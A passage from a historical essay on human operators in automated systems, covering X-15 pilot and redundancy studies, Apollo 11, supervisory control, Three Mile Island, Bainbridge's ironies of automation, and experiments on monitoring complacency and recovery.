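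Campbell and Shepler of Boeing, the manufacturer, argued that the pilot made up for this weight partly by making the mission more reliable. They treated the pilot as a component in parallel with the equipment. If two components in parallel can each do a job, the job fails only when both of them do. Dyna-Soar's pilot could do part, but not all, of the work of the flight controls, guidance, secondary power and environmental control. Like the psychologists behind the Fitts list, Campbell and Shepler also valued the pilot's ability to assess a situation and find another way to respond, though they did not try to quantify it.

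They illustrated the argument with a graph. They assumed that a glider with no duplicate systems and no help from the pilot would have 28 failures in every 1,000 missions, not counting the launch. Duplicating the systems reduces failures but adds weight. A pilot who can stand in for part of each system also reduces failures, so the glider needs fewer duplicates to reach a given reliability. A pilot who recovered half of the 28 failures would leave 14, with no duplicates.

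Campbell and Shepler called the graph qualitative, and they had not yet analysed which tasks the pilot could take over from which subsystem. The graph shows how much a pilot would help at various levels of effectiveness, but gives no evidence of how effective he would be. It also leaves out the pilot's own mistakes. A pilot who rescued 14 missions in 1,000 but caused 14 others to fail would add weight without improving the success rate.

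Boeing's engineers had to include a pilot because one of the programme's objectives was to explore reentry with a pilot on board. The reliability argument made his weight easier to accept. If reliability had been their only concern, they would have compared him with 1,400 pounds of duplicate equipment and chosen whichever prevented more failures.

### Counting rescues on the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. A B-52 bomber carried it up and released it, its rocket burned for a minute or so, and the pilot glided it down to a dry lake bed. By 1 November 1961 the bomber had carried it up 76 times and released it on 44 of those flights. Thirty others ended in an abort before release, and on the remaining two the crews deliberately kept it attached.

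Robert Nagel of the Air Force Flight Test Center thought that arguments about pilots and redundancy in spacecraft had relied too much on intuition, because nobody had kept suitable records. In *X-15 pilot-in-the-loop and redundancy evaluation*, published in NASA's *Research-Airplane-Committee Report on Conference on the Progress of the X-15 Project* (1961), he estimated how many of the X-15's 44 free flights would have succeeded without the pilot, without the aircraft's redundant systems, or without either.

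He began by going through status reports, pilots' reports, failure records and engineers' notebooks to list every problem on every flight, whether or not it seemed important. For each problem, he recorded what the pilot or a redundant system had done about it. He then worked out what would have happened to the flight without them.

Nagel set several rules to avoid flattering the pilot. He gave the pilot no credit for spotting or correcting a problem if something else would definitely have done so, and no blame for harm that would have happened anyway. He counted an incident only as a fraction when its outcome was very uncertain. He ignored problems with life support, since an unmanned aircraft would not need it. The imaginary unmanned X-15 was the same aircraft with the pilot replaced by simple guidance and automatic control of the kind available in 1961. Nagel assumed that this equipment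 never failed.

The table gives his results for the four cases. A mission counts as successful if it achieved either its primary or its alternate purpose. The last column combines problems before and after release.

| Case | Releases in 74 attempts | Successes after release, of 44 | Aircraft lost after release, of 44 | Overall successes, of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and redundancy (actual) | 44 | 43 | 0 | 43 |
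| Pilot only (estimate) | 36 | 27 | 14 | 24 |
| Redundancy only (estimate) | 34 | 24 | 18 | 20 |
| Neither (estimate) | 32 | 23 | 19 | 19 |

Nothing went wrong on 19 missions, so they would have succeeded with neither a pilot nor redundancy. Adding only the pilot raises the number of successes to 24, a gain of 5, and adding only redundancy raises it to 20, a gain of 1. Adding both raises it to 43, a gain of 24. The separate gains add up to only 6, so the other 18 successes needed both the pilot and redundancy.

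The pilot's contribution therefore depends on whether the aircraft has redundancy. The pilot adds 5 successes in an aircraft without it and 23 (43 − 20) in one with it. Redundancy likewise adds 1 success without a pilot and 19 with one. Jordan later said, in 1963, that people and machines are complementary, and Nagel's estimates show how strong that effect can be.

Hoey, who had worked on the X-15 programme, later explained in *X-15 Contributions to the X-30* why pilots and redundant equipment needed each other. A pilot can do little about a failure without an alternative system to turn to. An automatic system with spare equipment has to detect the fault and switch over, so its designers must assume in advance what kind of fault it will be. On one X-15 flight, the nose wheel came down by accident at four and a half times the speed of sound, and Hoey remarked that few designers would have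 prepared an automatic system for that.

The X-15's dampers, fast inner control loops that automatically steadied the aircraft against unwanted rolling and swinging, needed another machine as backup because a pilot could not fill in for them. Joseph Walker, an X-15 pilot, told the same NASA conference that without the dampers the aircraft was extremely difficult to control at high angles of attack, with the nose pointing well above the direction of travel. The pilots had asked for duplicate dampers but had not received them, so planners avoided flights from which a pilot could not recover if the dampers failed. After engineers changed the tail and installed a backup damper, pilots flew much steeper reentries.

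Nagel also estimated that with neither pilot nor redundancy, the programme would have lost 13 aircraft in 44 flights, when in fact it lost none. The estimate starts with 19 flights that would have ended in a crash after release and excludes six on which an earlier problem would have stopped the bomber from releasing the aircraft.

The pilot and redundancy also contributed to 16 of the 30 aborts. Redundancy alone caused 11 of these, since every duplicate part is one more thing that can break before launch, and the pilot alone caused only three. On 10 of the 16 flights, another problem would also have caused an abort or probably spoiled the mission, so Nagel counted six lost missions against the 24 gained.

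### How far to trust the count

Boeing made a similar study of the Bomarc, an unmanned anti-aircraft missile with little redundancy. Nagel had started from piloted X-15 flights and estimated how they would have gone without a pilot. Boeing's engineers did the reverse, starting from 60 actual Bomarc flights and estimating how they would have gone with one. The Bomarc's actual success rate was 43 percent, and Boeing estimated that it would have been 97 percent with a pilot and redundancy. Nagel's figures for the X-15 were almost the same, with an actual rate of 98 percent and an estimated rate of 43 percent without a pilot or redundancy.

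This agreement is the best evidence that Nagel's estimates were the right size, but it is weaker than it looks. There is no particular reason for a missile and a rocket plane to fail equally often, so some of the agreement must be luck. The two studies were also less independent than Nagel implied. According to Hoey, the analysts had collaborated on the ground rules, though not on the analysis.

Nobody flew an unmanned X-15, so every figure except those for the actual flights is an engineering judgement. Nagel's rules protected against obvious favouritism, but one of them probably made the unmanned version look worse. He changed the aircraft only by removing parts, and many of its spare systems were designed for a pilot to operate. Engineers designing an unmanned aircraft would have automated more of the switching. Mercury's first successful orbital flight, which was unmanned, had a device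 that switched to a spare power inverter when the main one failed. The estimate of 20 successes for redundancy without a pilot may therefore be too low. But the assumption that the automatic controls never failed pushes the estimate upward, and there is no way to tell which error is larger.

The estimates also depend on the automation of 1961. With redundancy but no pilot, the X-15 would have failed on 24 of 44 missions, or 55 percent. Almost any competent pilot meets the break-even condition at that failure rate, but the same pilot might not if the machine failed only once in a thousand flights.

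Nagel's definition of redundancy makes the pilot and the equipment look more dependent on each other than they were. He counted emergency provisions and fail-safe devices as redundancy, along with duplicate systems. If a pilot lost one instrument and used another to get home, Nagel counted the rescue as needing both pilot and redundancy. Counting flights rather than incidents has a similar effect, as Nagel recognised. The 25 flights with trouble had 47 incidents between them. If the pilot alone handled one incident and a spare system alone handled another, the flight still needed both. After release, the pilot alone handled 7 of the 25 incidents that threatened a primary mission, but he alone saved only 2 of the 14 threatened missions.

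Hoey's totals for the same study are 47 flights, 15 aircraft lost and 11 extra aborts. They differ from Nagel's mainly because Hoey's data run to 15 January 1962, two and a half months later, and include three more flights. Those flights could explain the two additional losses but not the lower number of aborts, since Nagel had already counted 12 in the first 44 flights. Someone had apparently revised at least one judgement or changed the way of counting, which shows how much these numbers depend on the analyst.

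### Errors and a fatal crash

Wilson and Gaffney (1964), in *Man's Reliability in the X-15 Aerospace System*, counted human failures as well as rescues. Studying only rescues tends to make people look good. They found that the pilot's unplanned actions had nearly doubled the number of completed flights, which is close to Nagel's increase from 20 to 43. But the team that prepared the aircraft for launch, which included the pilot, made 10 additional launches possible by overcoming malfunctions and caused 13 missions to fail through its errors. Maintenance crews caused another 6 failures in 164 attempts.

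The prelaunch team thus lost slightly more missions than it rescued, which shows how misleading a list of rescues can be. The programme would not necessarily have done better without the team, because somebody had to prepare the aircraft, and the team also supported 92 routine launches. Wilson and Gaffney put the combined reliability of all the X-15's personnel at 0.84, whereas McDonnell had set the Mercury crew's reliability at 1.

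The X-15's only fatal accident happened on 15 November 1967, when Major Michael Adams was flying the third aircraft. It had an adaptive control system, which automatically adjusted how strongly the controls responded as conditions changed. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only flight accident to kill the crew of an aerospace vehicle with such a system.

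Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight from the records. Starting a minute after release, sparks from a motor in a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had required the experimenters to test the equipment for flight conditions, since they did not consider it critical. Adams reported warning lights for the computer and the instruments, and then the loss of two of his dampers. The ground controller acknowledged the reports and kept telling him that he looked "real good".

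Adams was meanwhile performing a precise manoeuvre using an attitude indicator with two modes. He had selected the rarely used one, and his control inputs suggest that he later read the display as if it were in the normal mode. The aircraft drifted sideways and went into a spin. It recovered after three turns, but the adaptive system then began driving the control surfaces back and forth as far and as fast as they would go. The aircraft broke apart 17 seconds later.

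The original investigators judged that Adams had confused his indicators, perhaps because of distraction or vertigo. Barshi and colleagues gave a larger role to the aircraft's systems and ground control. In their view, Adams had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance and probably could not recognise what was wrong. They think he forgot to switch off the adaptive system when he took manual control, and that switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation. They also think the aircraft was very likely recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when the warnings appeared.

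The electrical disturbance was a common-cause failure that disrupted both the automatic controls and the instruments Adams needed to take over from them. Ground radar provided independent information, and one person on the ground noticed that it disagreed with the data from the aircraft. But the mission continued, and a separate sensor can compensate for a common-cause failure only if someone acts on its readings.

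The X-15 lost one aircraft in 199 flights with a pilot on board, compared with Nagel's estimate of 13 in 44 without a pilot or redundancy. The 1967 accident therefore does not overturn the case for a pilot in this aircraft, even if the pilot was entirely responsible. It does complicate the idea of the pilot as a spare part connected in parallel, because Adams and the automation were working the same controls at the same time and interfering with each other.

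### Apollo

A pilot who takes over from a machine needs controls that still work. One of Mercury's manual modes linked the stick mechanically to the thruster valves, so it would have worked even after a complete loss of electrical power. Walker had warned the NASA conference in 1961 that later craft could not have such a direct link for the whole mission and would have to use electrical signals. In Apollo, those signals went through a computer.

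In *Digital Apollo*, a history of human and machine in spaceflight, Mindell devotes a chapter to whether the Apollo computer should depend on reliability or repair. The designers at first expected astronauts to replace failed modules during the flight. Cooper's 1963 flight, in which moisture disabled the automatic controls, did more than any other for the pilot's reputation as a backup. But the moisture damage also made NASA want the electronics sealed. A sealed computer is hard to repair in space, so the flight helped to end the plan for astronauts to serve as a backup by repairing the computer.

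On 20 July 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were descending to the Moon when their computer began to sound alarms. Signals from a radar not needed for the landing were taking up so much computing time that the computer could not finish its work. The crew did not know what the alarms meant, but engineers in Houston recognised them as a sign of overload and told the crew to carry on. The software repeatedly restarted itself, dropped the less important tasks and kept the guidance running.

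The computer's programmers had not foreseen the radar trouble, but they had prepared for an overload from any cause, much as Brandner had prepared for the effects of a rocket's failure. Unlike his system, theirs did not have to abandon the mission. The crew and controllers helped at this point by letting the computer continue. If they had ended the landing at the first alarm, they would have spoiled a descent the computer could still guide.

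Armstrong then saw that the automatic guidance was taking them towards a crater surrounded by boulders. He took manual control, flew past it and landed on smoother ground. His intervention was essential, although the computer had not malfunctioned. It had no information about the boulders, which Armstrong could see through the window.

Even under manual control, Armstrong flew the lunar module through its computer. When he moved his stick, the computer calculated which thrusters to fire to produce the attitude he wanted. When he flicked a switch to change the rate of descent, it adjusted the engine. If the computer had failed, he would have lost both the automatic landing and this form of manual control. For that case, the lunar module carried a second, simpler computer to get the crew back to orbit.

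## From operator to supervisor, 1970–1997

Armstrong's stick sent its signals through a computer, but he was still steering. During the 1970s computers became cheap and small enough to do the steering too, and the person's job became giving them instructions and watching the result. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, Sheridan (2020) divides 1940 to 1985 into three phases. Engineers first studied displays and controls, then modelled the whole loop with the operator inside it, and finally used computers to help operators make decisions and to carry those decisions out.

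Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the main theorist of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Much of his early work concerned teleoperators, machines with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance, for example on the sea bed. A vehicle without a cable must communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. At a depth of 1,500 metres, a command takes a second to arrive and the operator waits another second to see its effect. The operator's own delay of a quarter of a second brings the total to 2.25 seconds. The crossover formula then requires w to stay below about 0.7 radians per second, or one cycle every nine seconds. The operator can more easily send one instruction for a whole movement and let a computer on the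 vehicle close the fast loop.

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, describe a supervisory system called SUPERMAN. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and supervised the machine as it did the well-defined parts. To have it unscrew a nut, the operator placed the arm on the nut and pressed a button. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled gently. If it met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, turned back and tried again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control handle. But because the arm had moved and the handle had not, the system had to realign them before manual control could begin.

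Sheridan's *Automation* lists six functions of a supervisor: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. In the nut example, the operator decides which nut to remove, enters the commands, watches the arm, works out why it has stopped, takes the handle if necessary and writes a better program next time. The resilience argument depends mainly on monitoring, diagnosis and intervention, and a supervisor may go for months without having to diagnose a problem or intervene.

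### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) set out a scale of ten levels between human and computer control. According to Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Sheridan and Verplank built the scale by assigning verbs such as "selects", "approves", "starts" and "tells" to either the person or the computer. Baum and Laux's example of approval and veto comes from a later version of the scale.

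| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes all the decisions and hands the job to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
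| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

Suppose an operator is using a remote-controlled arm to remove several nuts, one of which is on a rusty bolt that will snap if the arm turns the nut. At level 3, the computer suggests starting with this nut, but the operator still has to choose and may pick another after looking at the video. At level 5, the computer has already chosen the nut and waits for approval. The operator has the same video but less reason to study it, since approving only takes pressing a button. At level 7, the computer turns the nut without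 asking, and the operator learns about the bolt when the computer reports that it has snapped.

The scale ranks who decides and who gets told, but it doesn't measure how much the person understands.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania used their authority to start or stop the pumps and override the automatic safety systems.

Early that morning, the pumps feeding water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, and a relief valve opened as designed to let off pressure. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it. A light on the control panel went out because the control system had stopped signalling the valve to open, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

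About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. The operators reduced their flow because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a connected tank they used to judge how much water was in the system, and they had been trained not to let it fill completely. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to distinguish the important ones.

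The leak continued for more than two hours, until the staff closed a second valve in the same pipe. By one account, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it. About half the core melted. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency pumps running.

The crew needed an indicator connected to the valve itself. More power to intervene would not have helped, since they used the power they had to turn off the cooling. If that account is right, the newcomer's suggestion also supports the earlier point about independence, because the newcomer had not spent two hours interpreting every reading on the assumption that the valve was shut.

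Strauch (2017) writes in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that after the accident, managers, designers and regulators called for eliminating operators from such systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow blamed the plant instead. He argued that in a system this complex and closely connected, small faults would sometimes combine in ways that neither operators nor designers had anticipated.

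### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known explanation of why it is so hard to remove people from a system by automating it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. But the designer is also a person, and design errors can be a major source of trouble. The designer can also remove only the tasks he knows how to automate. The operator gets the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for doing them. Most of the remaining work is monitoring the automation and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

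People are poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's experiments, which Fitts and colleagues had also relied on, and concludes that even a highly motivated person can keep watching for only about half an hour when little happens on the display. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers often try to hold operators' attention by making them keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

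A deeper problem with monitoring is that the operator can't check the computer's decisions as they happen. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and more accurately than a person, using more information. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is odd to rely on human judgment for this if the company automated the task because that judgment was not good enough.

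Bainbridge then argues that monitoring leaves operators less able to take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, and the process settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots and sets it oscillating. Unused skills deteriorate, so after years of watching, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of how the plant works fades too, and people acquire it largely by running the plant and seeing the results. The first supervisors had been manual operators and still had that knowledge, but their successors would never have had the practice.

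Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing before taking over. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. In an emergency there is no time for this. Something has probably also gone wrong with the process, so it needs unusual actions, and the takeover demands more skill than ordinary operation from someone who has had less practice.

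The earlier calculation assumed that the person performs equally well as the automation improves. If Bainbridge is right, the share of failures the operator misses, r, rises as the machine's failure rate, p, falls. With the better machine, where p = 0.0001, an operator who missed one failure in ten had to spoil fewer than about one sound operation in 11,000. If the same operator now misses eight in ten because failures are rarer, the limit falls to one in 50,000.

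### Argument and evidence in Bainbridge's paper

Most of this is argument. Bainbridge cites studies for the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators and for the decline in attention, but only asserts that skills deteriorate with disuse. She says people with data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it because the figures were hard to interpret. Her claim that deskilled work damages morale rests partly on one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching the process to manual. She also cites a preliminary study of operators' health and sense of achievement, but its correlations can't show that the control system caused the differences.

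Her statement about attention is also stronger than the evidence. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, the watchers missed roughly a sixth of the signals in the first half-hour and a quarter after that. This decline is serious for a safety system, but it doesn't make monitoring impossible. However, Mackworth's signals came far more often than failures do in a good automatic plant.

There was better evidence that taking part helps. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automatic one. But Bainbridge didn't report how many real takeovers there had been or how many had succeeded, so her paper can't show how large r was in any plant. Her argument gives good reason to expect r to rise, but experiments are needed to measure by how much.

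### Her remedies

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut down automatically. If the process can wait several minutes while someone works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is enough. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the process. When a failure develops somewhat more slowly, operators can sometimes gain time with responses practised until they need little thought.

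Bainbridge also argued that automation should fail obviously. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she said controllers should watch for unusual movements as well as correct them. The Fitts list had counted gradual decline in performance, rather than sudden failure, as a human advantage, but she thought computers should not imitate it because a slow decline is harder to notice. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to make them by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

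Operators could preserve their skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies. Bainbridge thought it absurd to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the plant "to provide intelligence". She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, might need the greatest investment in training.

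Lisanne Bainbridge was cautious about using computers to help people make decisions. In one study she cites, computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot improved overall control in a simulated cockpit, where there was more to do.

### Measuring missed failures

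NASA's system for collecting pilots' incident reports already had a category for poor monitoring. Its 1976 coding manual defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An investigator can easily apply this label after an accident, but it explains little unless someone can show when complacency occurs.

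Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tried to do this in two experiments with 40 people. Each person flew a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions, keeping a target centred with a joystick and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some groups and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

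*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), gives more detail about what appears to be the first of these experiments. The 24 participants were aged 19 to 43. In each ten-minute block, 16 faults appeared on four gauges. The automation corrected 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability. The participant had ten seconds to correct each of the others. For the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the automation did not work at all.

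People whose automation varied soon caught more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. People whose automation was constant caught far fewer, and the difference was significant in every block after the first. The constant group improved when the automation stopped working, but still caught fewer faults than the other group. Reaction times and performance on the other tasks were about the same in both groups, so the people who caught more faults had not simply neglected their flying.

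Participants monitored automation with constant high reliability no worse than automation with constant low reliability. This seems to conflict with Bainbridge's claim that better automation makes worse monitors. But the 24 participants were divided among four conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Even the more reliable automation also missed one fault in eight, which is very bad by industrial standards. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could also limit performance when reliability was between 99 and 100 percent, but they hadn't tested this.

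"Complacency" doesn't fully describe the participants' behavior, given their instructions. The experimenters told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the monitoring was automated, but also that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it. Someone who checked the gauges only occasionally was partly doing as asked. In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. The trouble thus came from giving people other work while they monitored, which employers tend to do once automation has freed up some of their workers' time.

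In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They link it to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automatic system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Both depend partly on where people direct their attention.

### Measuring recovery

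Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied what happens after people notice a failure. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The five levels of control ranged from deciding unaided to leaving the decision entirely to the program. The program then failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

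People who had been less involved took longer to make decisions after the failure. They also had poorer situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. People under full automation perceived the basic information about as well as the others but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one, which is a more specific explanation than boredom. A better display might not solve the problem, because these people had seen the information.

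Kaber and Endsley then tried to find a level of automation that would keep people involved. They divided each task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and defined ten levels by assigning these functions to the person, the computer or both. In a simulation, thirty students had to eliminate as many coloured boxes as possible before the boxes drifted to the centre of a screen. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation handed control to the students three times, for a minute each time.

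While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when the computer also helped generate strategies. But Endsley reports in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* that in the failure trials, people recovered most slowly when they had been queuing tasks for the machine to carry out. A fuller analysis by Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, likewise found that people recovered better if they had kept some part in implementation. The help that most improved performance while the automation worked could therefore leave people less prepared for a failure.

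These experiments were too short to test Bainbridge's claim about skill. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues found no lasting harm when people took back a task after ten minutes of automation, but that is too little time to forget how to use a joystick. Results from students working with coloured boxes also may not apply to a power plant. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agree with his later view that the models behind levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The experiments show that passive monitoring can harm detection and recovery, but not which level of automation a designer should choose.

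### Billings's conditions

Charles Billings, a physician and aviation safety researcher who had helped write NASA's 1976 manual, proposed an answer that he called human-centred automation. He developed it in reports for NASA during the 1990s and in his book *Aviation Automation* (1997). He started from the fact that pilots are responsible for a flight's safety, and argued that they must therefore be in command. To command effectively they must be involved, and to be involved they must be informed. They must also be able to monitor the automation, which therefore has to behave predictably. Since people make mistakes, the automation should monitor them as well. Finally, people must know what the automation is set to do, and it must have information about what they intend to do.

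The requirement about intent is the least obvious, and an accident near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows why it matters. The crew of a Boeing 757 wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which was marked R on their map. According to Endsley, they entered R into the flight computer, but in its database R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned left, away from Cali, and more than a minute passed before the crew noticed. They spent several more minutes trying to understand what had happened, while the aircraft continued to descend. It hit a mountain, killing nearly everyone on board. The computer had no way to detect that the crew meant Rozo, so it steered for Romeo without their realising.

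Billings's starting point is about authority and accountability, but the conditions he derived from it are also conditions for resilience. A rescue requires several steps. Let n be the probability that the person notices a failure, d the probability of then diagnosing it correctly, and a the probability of then taking the right action in time. The person succeeds only if all three happen, so

r = 1 − nda.

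If each probability is 0.9, the person rescues about 73 percent of the failures, and r is about 0.27. If a passive monitor notices just one failure in five (n = 0.2) and d and a stay at 0.9, the rescue rate falls to about 16 percent. Perfect training in emergency actions (a = 1) raises it only to 18 percent. Doubling the chance of noticing instead raises it to about 32 percent.

Designers can influence each of these numbers. Involvement helps people notice that something is wrong, and accurate information about the plant and what the machine is set to do helps them diagnose it. Command gives them the means to act, although they also need skill and time, which Billings's conditions don't guarantee. At Three Mile Island the operators knew that something was wrong and had the controls to correct it, but they had almost no chance of diagnosing it correctly. After Billings, anyone using the resilience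 argument had to show that the design made a rescue possible, not just that a person was present and might improvise a solution. Systems engineers later turned several of his conditions into principles of resilience.

The conditions can conflict with each other and with other goals. More involvement gives a person more opportunities to spoil a sound operation, which raises q. Providing more information can mean a hundred alarms in a few minutes. Billings also gave no measure of how involved or informed a pilot had to be, so a manufacturer could claim that almost any cockpit satisfied the principles.

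### Which problems persisted

Barry Strauch, who had investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared Bainbridge's argument with later accidents in a 2017 review. Several match it closely. In 1985 an engine lost power on a Boeing 747 high over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive before the pilots recovered. Bainbridge had described how a controller can hide a fault in this way, by compensating for it until it no longer can.

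In another case, a cruise ship's captains entered unsuitable settings into its automatic steering and then left the bridge. When the ship began making larger turns than expected, the second mate switched to manual control, but his corrections made it swing further from side to side. The ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Bainbridge had warned that an operator who took over might make a process oscillate and be unable to tell whether the machine or his own control was at fault.

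Monitoring remained a problem too. Strauch describes airliner accidents in 1984, 2009 and 2013 in which pilots relied on an automatic throttle to control speed and failed to notice in time that the speed was wrong. The throttle had malfunctioned in the first two accidents, but in the third it had switched to a mode that no longer controlled speed, which neither the pilots nor their instructors knew it could do. Alarms, one of Bainbridge's main remedies, sometimes made diagnosis harder. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, the control room received alarms almost at once, but for 17 hours the operators and their supervisors attributed them to a harmless gap in the flow. They restarted the pumps twice, which forced more oil out through the break.

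The evidence on skill is more mixed. The airline in the 2013 accident discouraged its pilots from flying by hand, contrary to Bainbridge's advice. But in a 1994 crash in Ohio, the captain had failed a flight test before he had any experience with aircraft automation, so automation may have hidden a weakness it hadn't caused. It is hard to tell from an accident whether someone gradually lost skill, because investigators rarely know how well the person would have performed years earlier. Later research on people who use AI has the same difficulty. Strauch gives no accident that clearly resulted from low morale or loss of status, so that part of Bainbridge's argument has much less support.

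A list of accidents has the opposite bias to a list of rescues, because it omits flights on which automation prevented an error or a crew took over successfully. Strauch acknowledges that accidents became less frequent. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were common in the United States. As of 2017, the country's most recent fatal jet airliner accident had been in 2013. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, including devices that warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft. Fitts and colleagues had recommended in 1951 that machines monitor people, as these devices do.

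The problems therefore persisted. The U.S. Air Force, drawing on about four decades of experience and research, still listed reduced situation awareness and poor performance outside the loop among the challenges of automation. But these problems didn't make automated systems more dangerous overall. If p falls far enough, the total number of failures can fall even while people get worse at recovering from them.

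Training fell furthest short of what Bainbridge had recommended. Strauch argues that designers added functions faster than companies taught people to use them, because training costs money and companies have little incentive to provide more than the law requires. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that pilots were often teaching themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights.

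## Human in the loop as a resilience principle, 2006–2018

Strauch's list of accidents left out successful takeovers. A safety engineer who learns only from such lists sees people mostly when they make mistakes. In 2006 Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited *Resilience Engineering*, a book about how systems, and the people in them, keep working when conditions change. Jackson later collected its ideas and others into a list of design principles. He calls the book pioneering but notes that most of it concerns organisations rather than machines.

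### Why variability can help

Engineers had long treated variation in human performance as a defect. Elaine Thorpe, a human-systems specialist at Boeing, said in her conference talk *The Human Role in Resilience Engineering* (2012) that engineers usually ask how much the human contributes to system error and want the answer as a probability. Most methods of estimating this probability count physical actions, such as pressing buttons, and few include thinking. Such estimates also leave out cases where a person rescues the system in a way nobody had planned. Thorpe preferred to ask what goes right, since more events go right than wrong.

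The case for variability starts from the difference between how designers and managers imagine work and how people actually do it. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) gives a recent version of this argument. Whoever writes a procedure has to guess the conditions in which people will use it. Some guesses will be wrong, and the person doing the work has to adjust.

One of their examples is a 1996 study of heart surgery by Cook and Woods. A hospital had new equipment for monitoring patients, but its standard display did not let the anaesthetic team follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians labelled and zeroed every channel and rearranged the screen. The staff came to call this the "normal" screen, even though someone had to rebuild it every time. A count of errors would have shown that the monitor worked, but not that it depended on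 this preparation.

The same kind of adjustment can also cause failures. Hollnagel describes people as constantly trading efficiency against thoroughness. The University of St Andrews' *Resilience Engineering*, a web guide to the field, explains that too much efficiency leads to wrong actions for lack of analysis, while too much thoroughness leads to actions that come too late. Acting on a quick reading of the gauges may work for an operator one day and fail on another.

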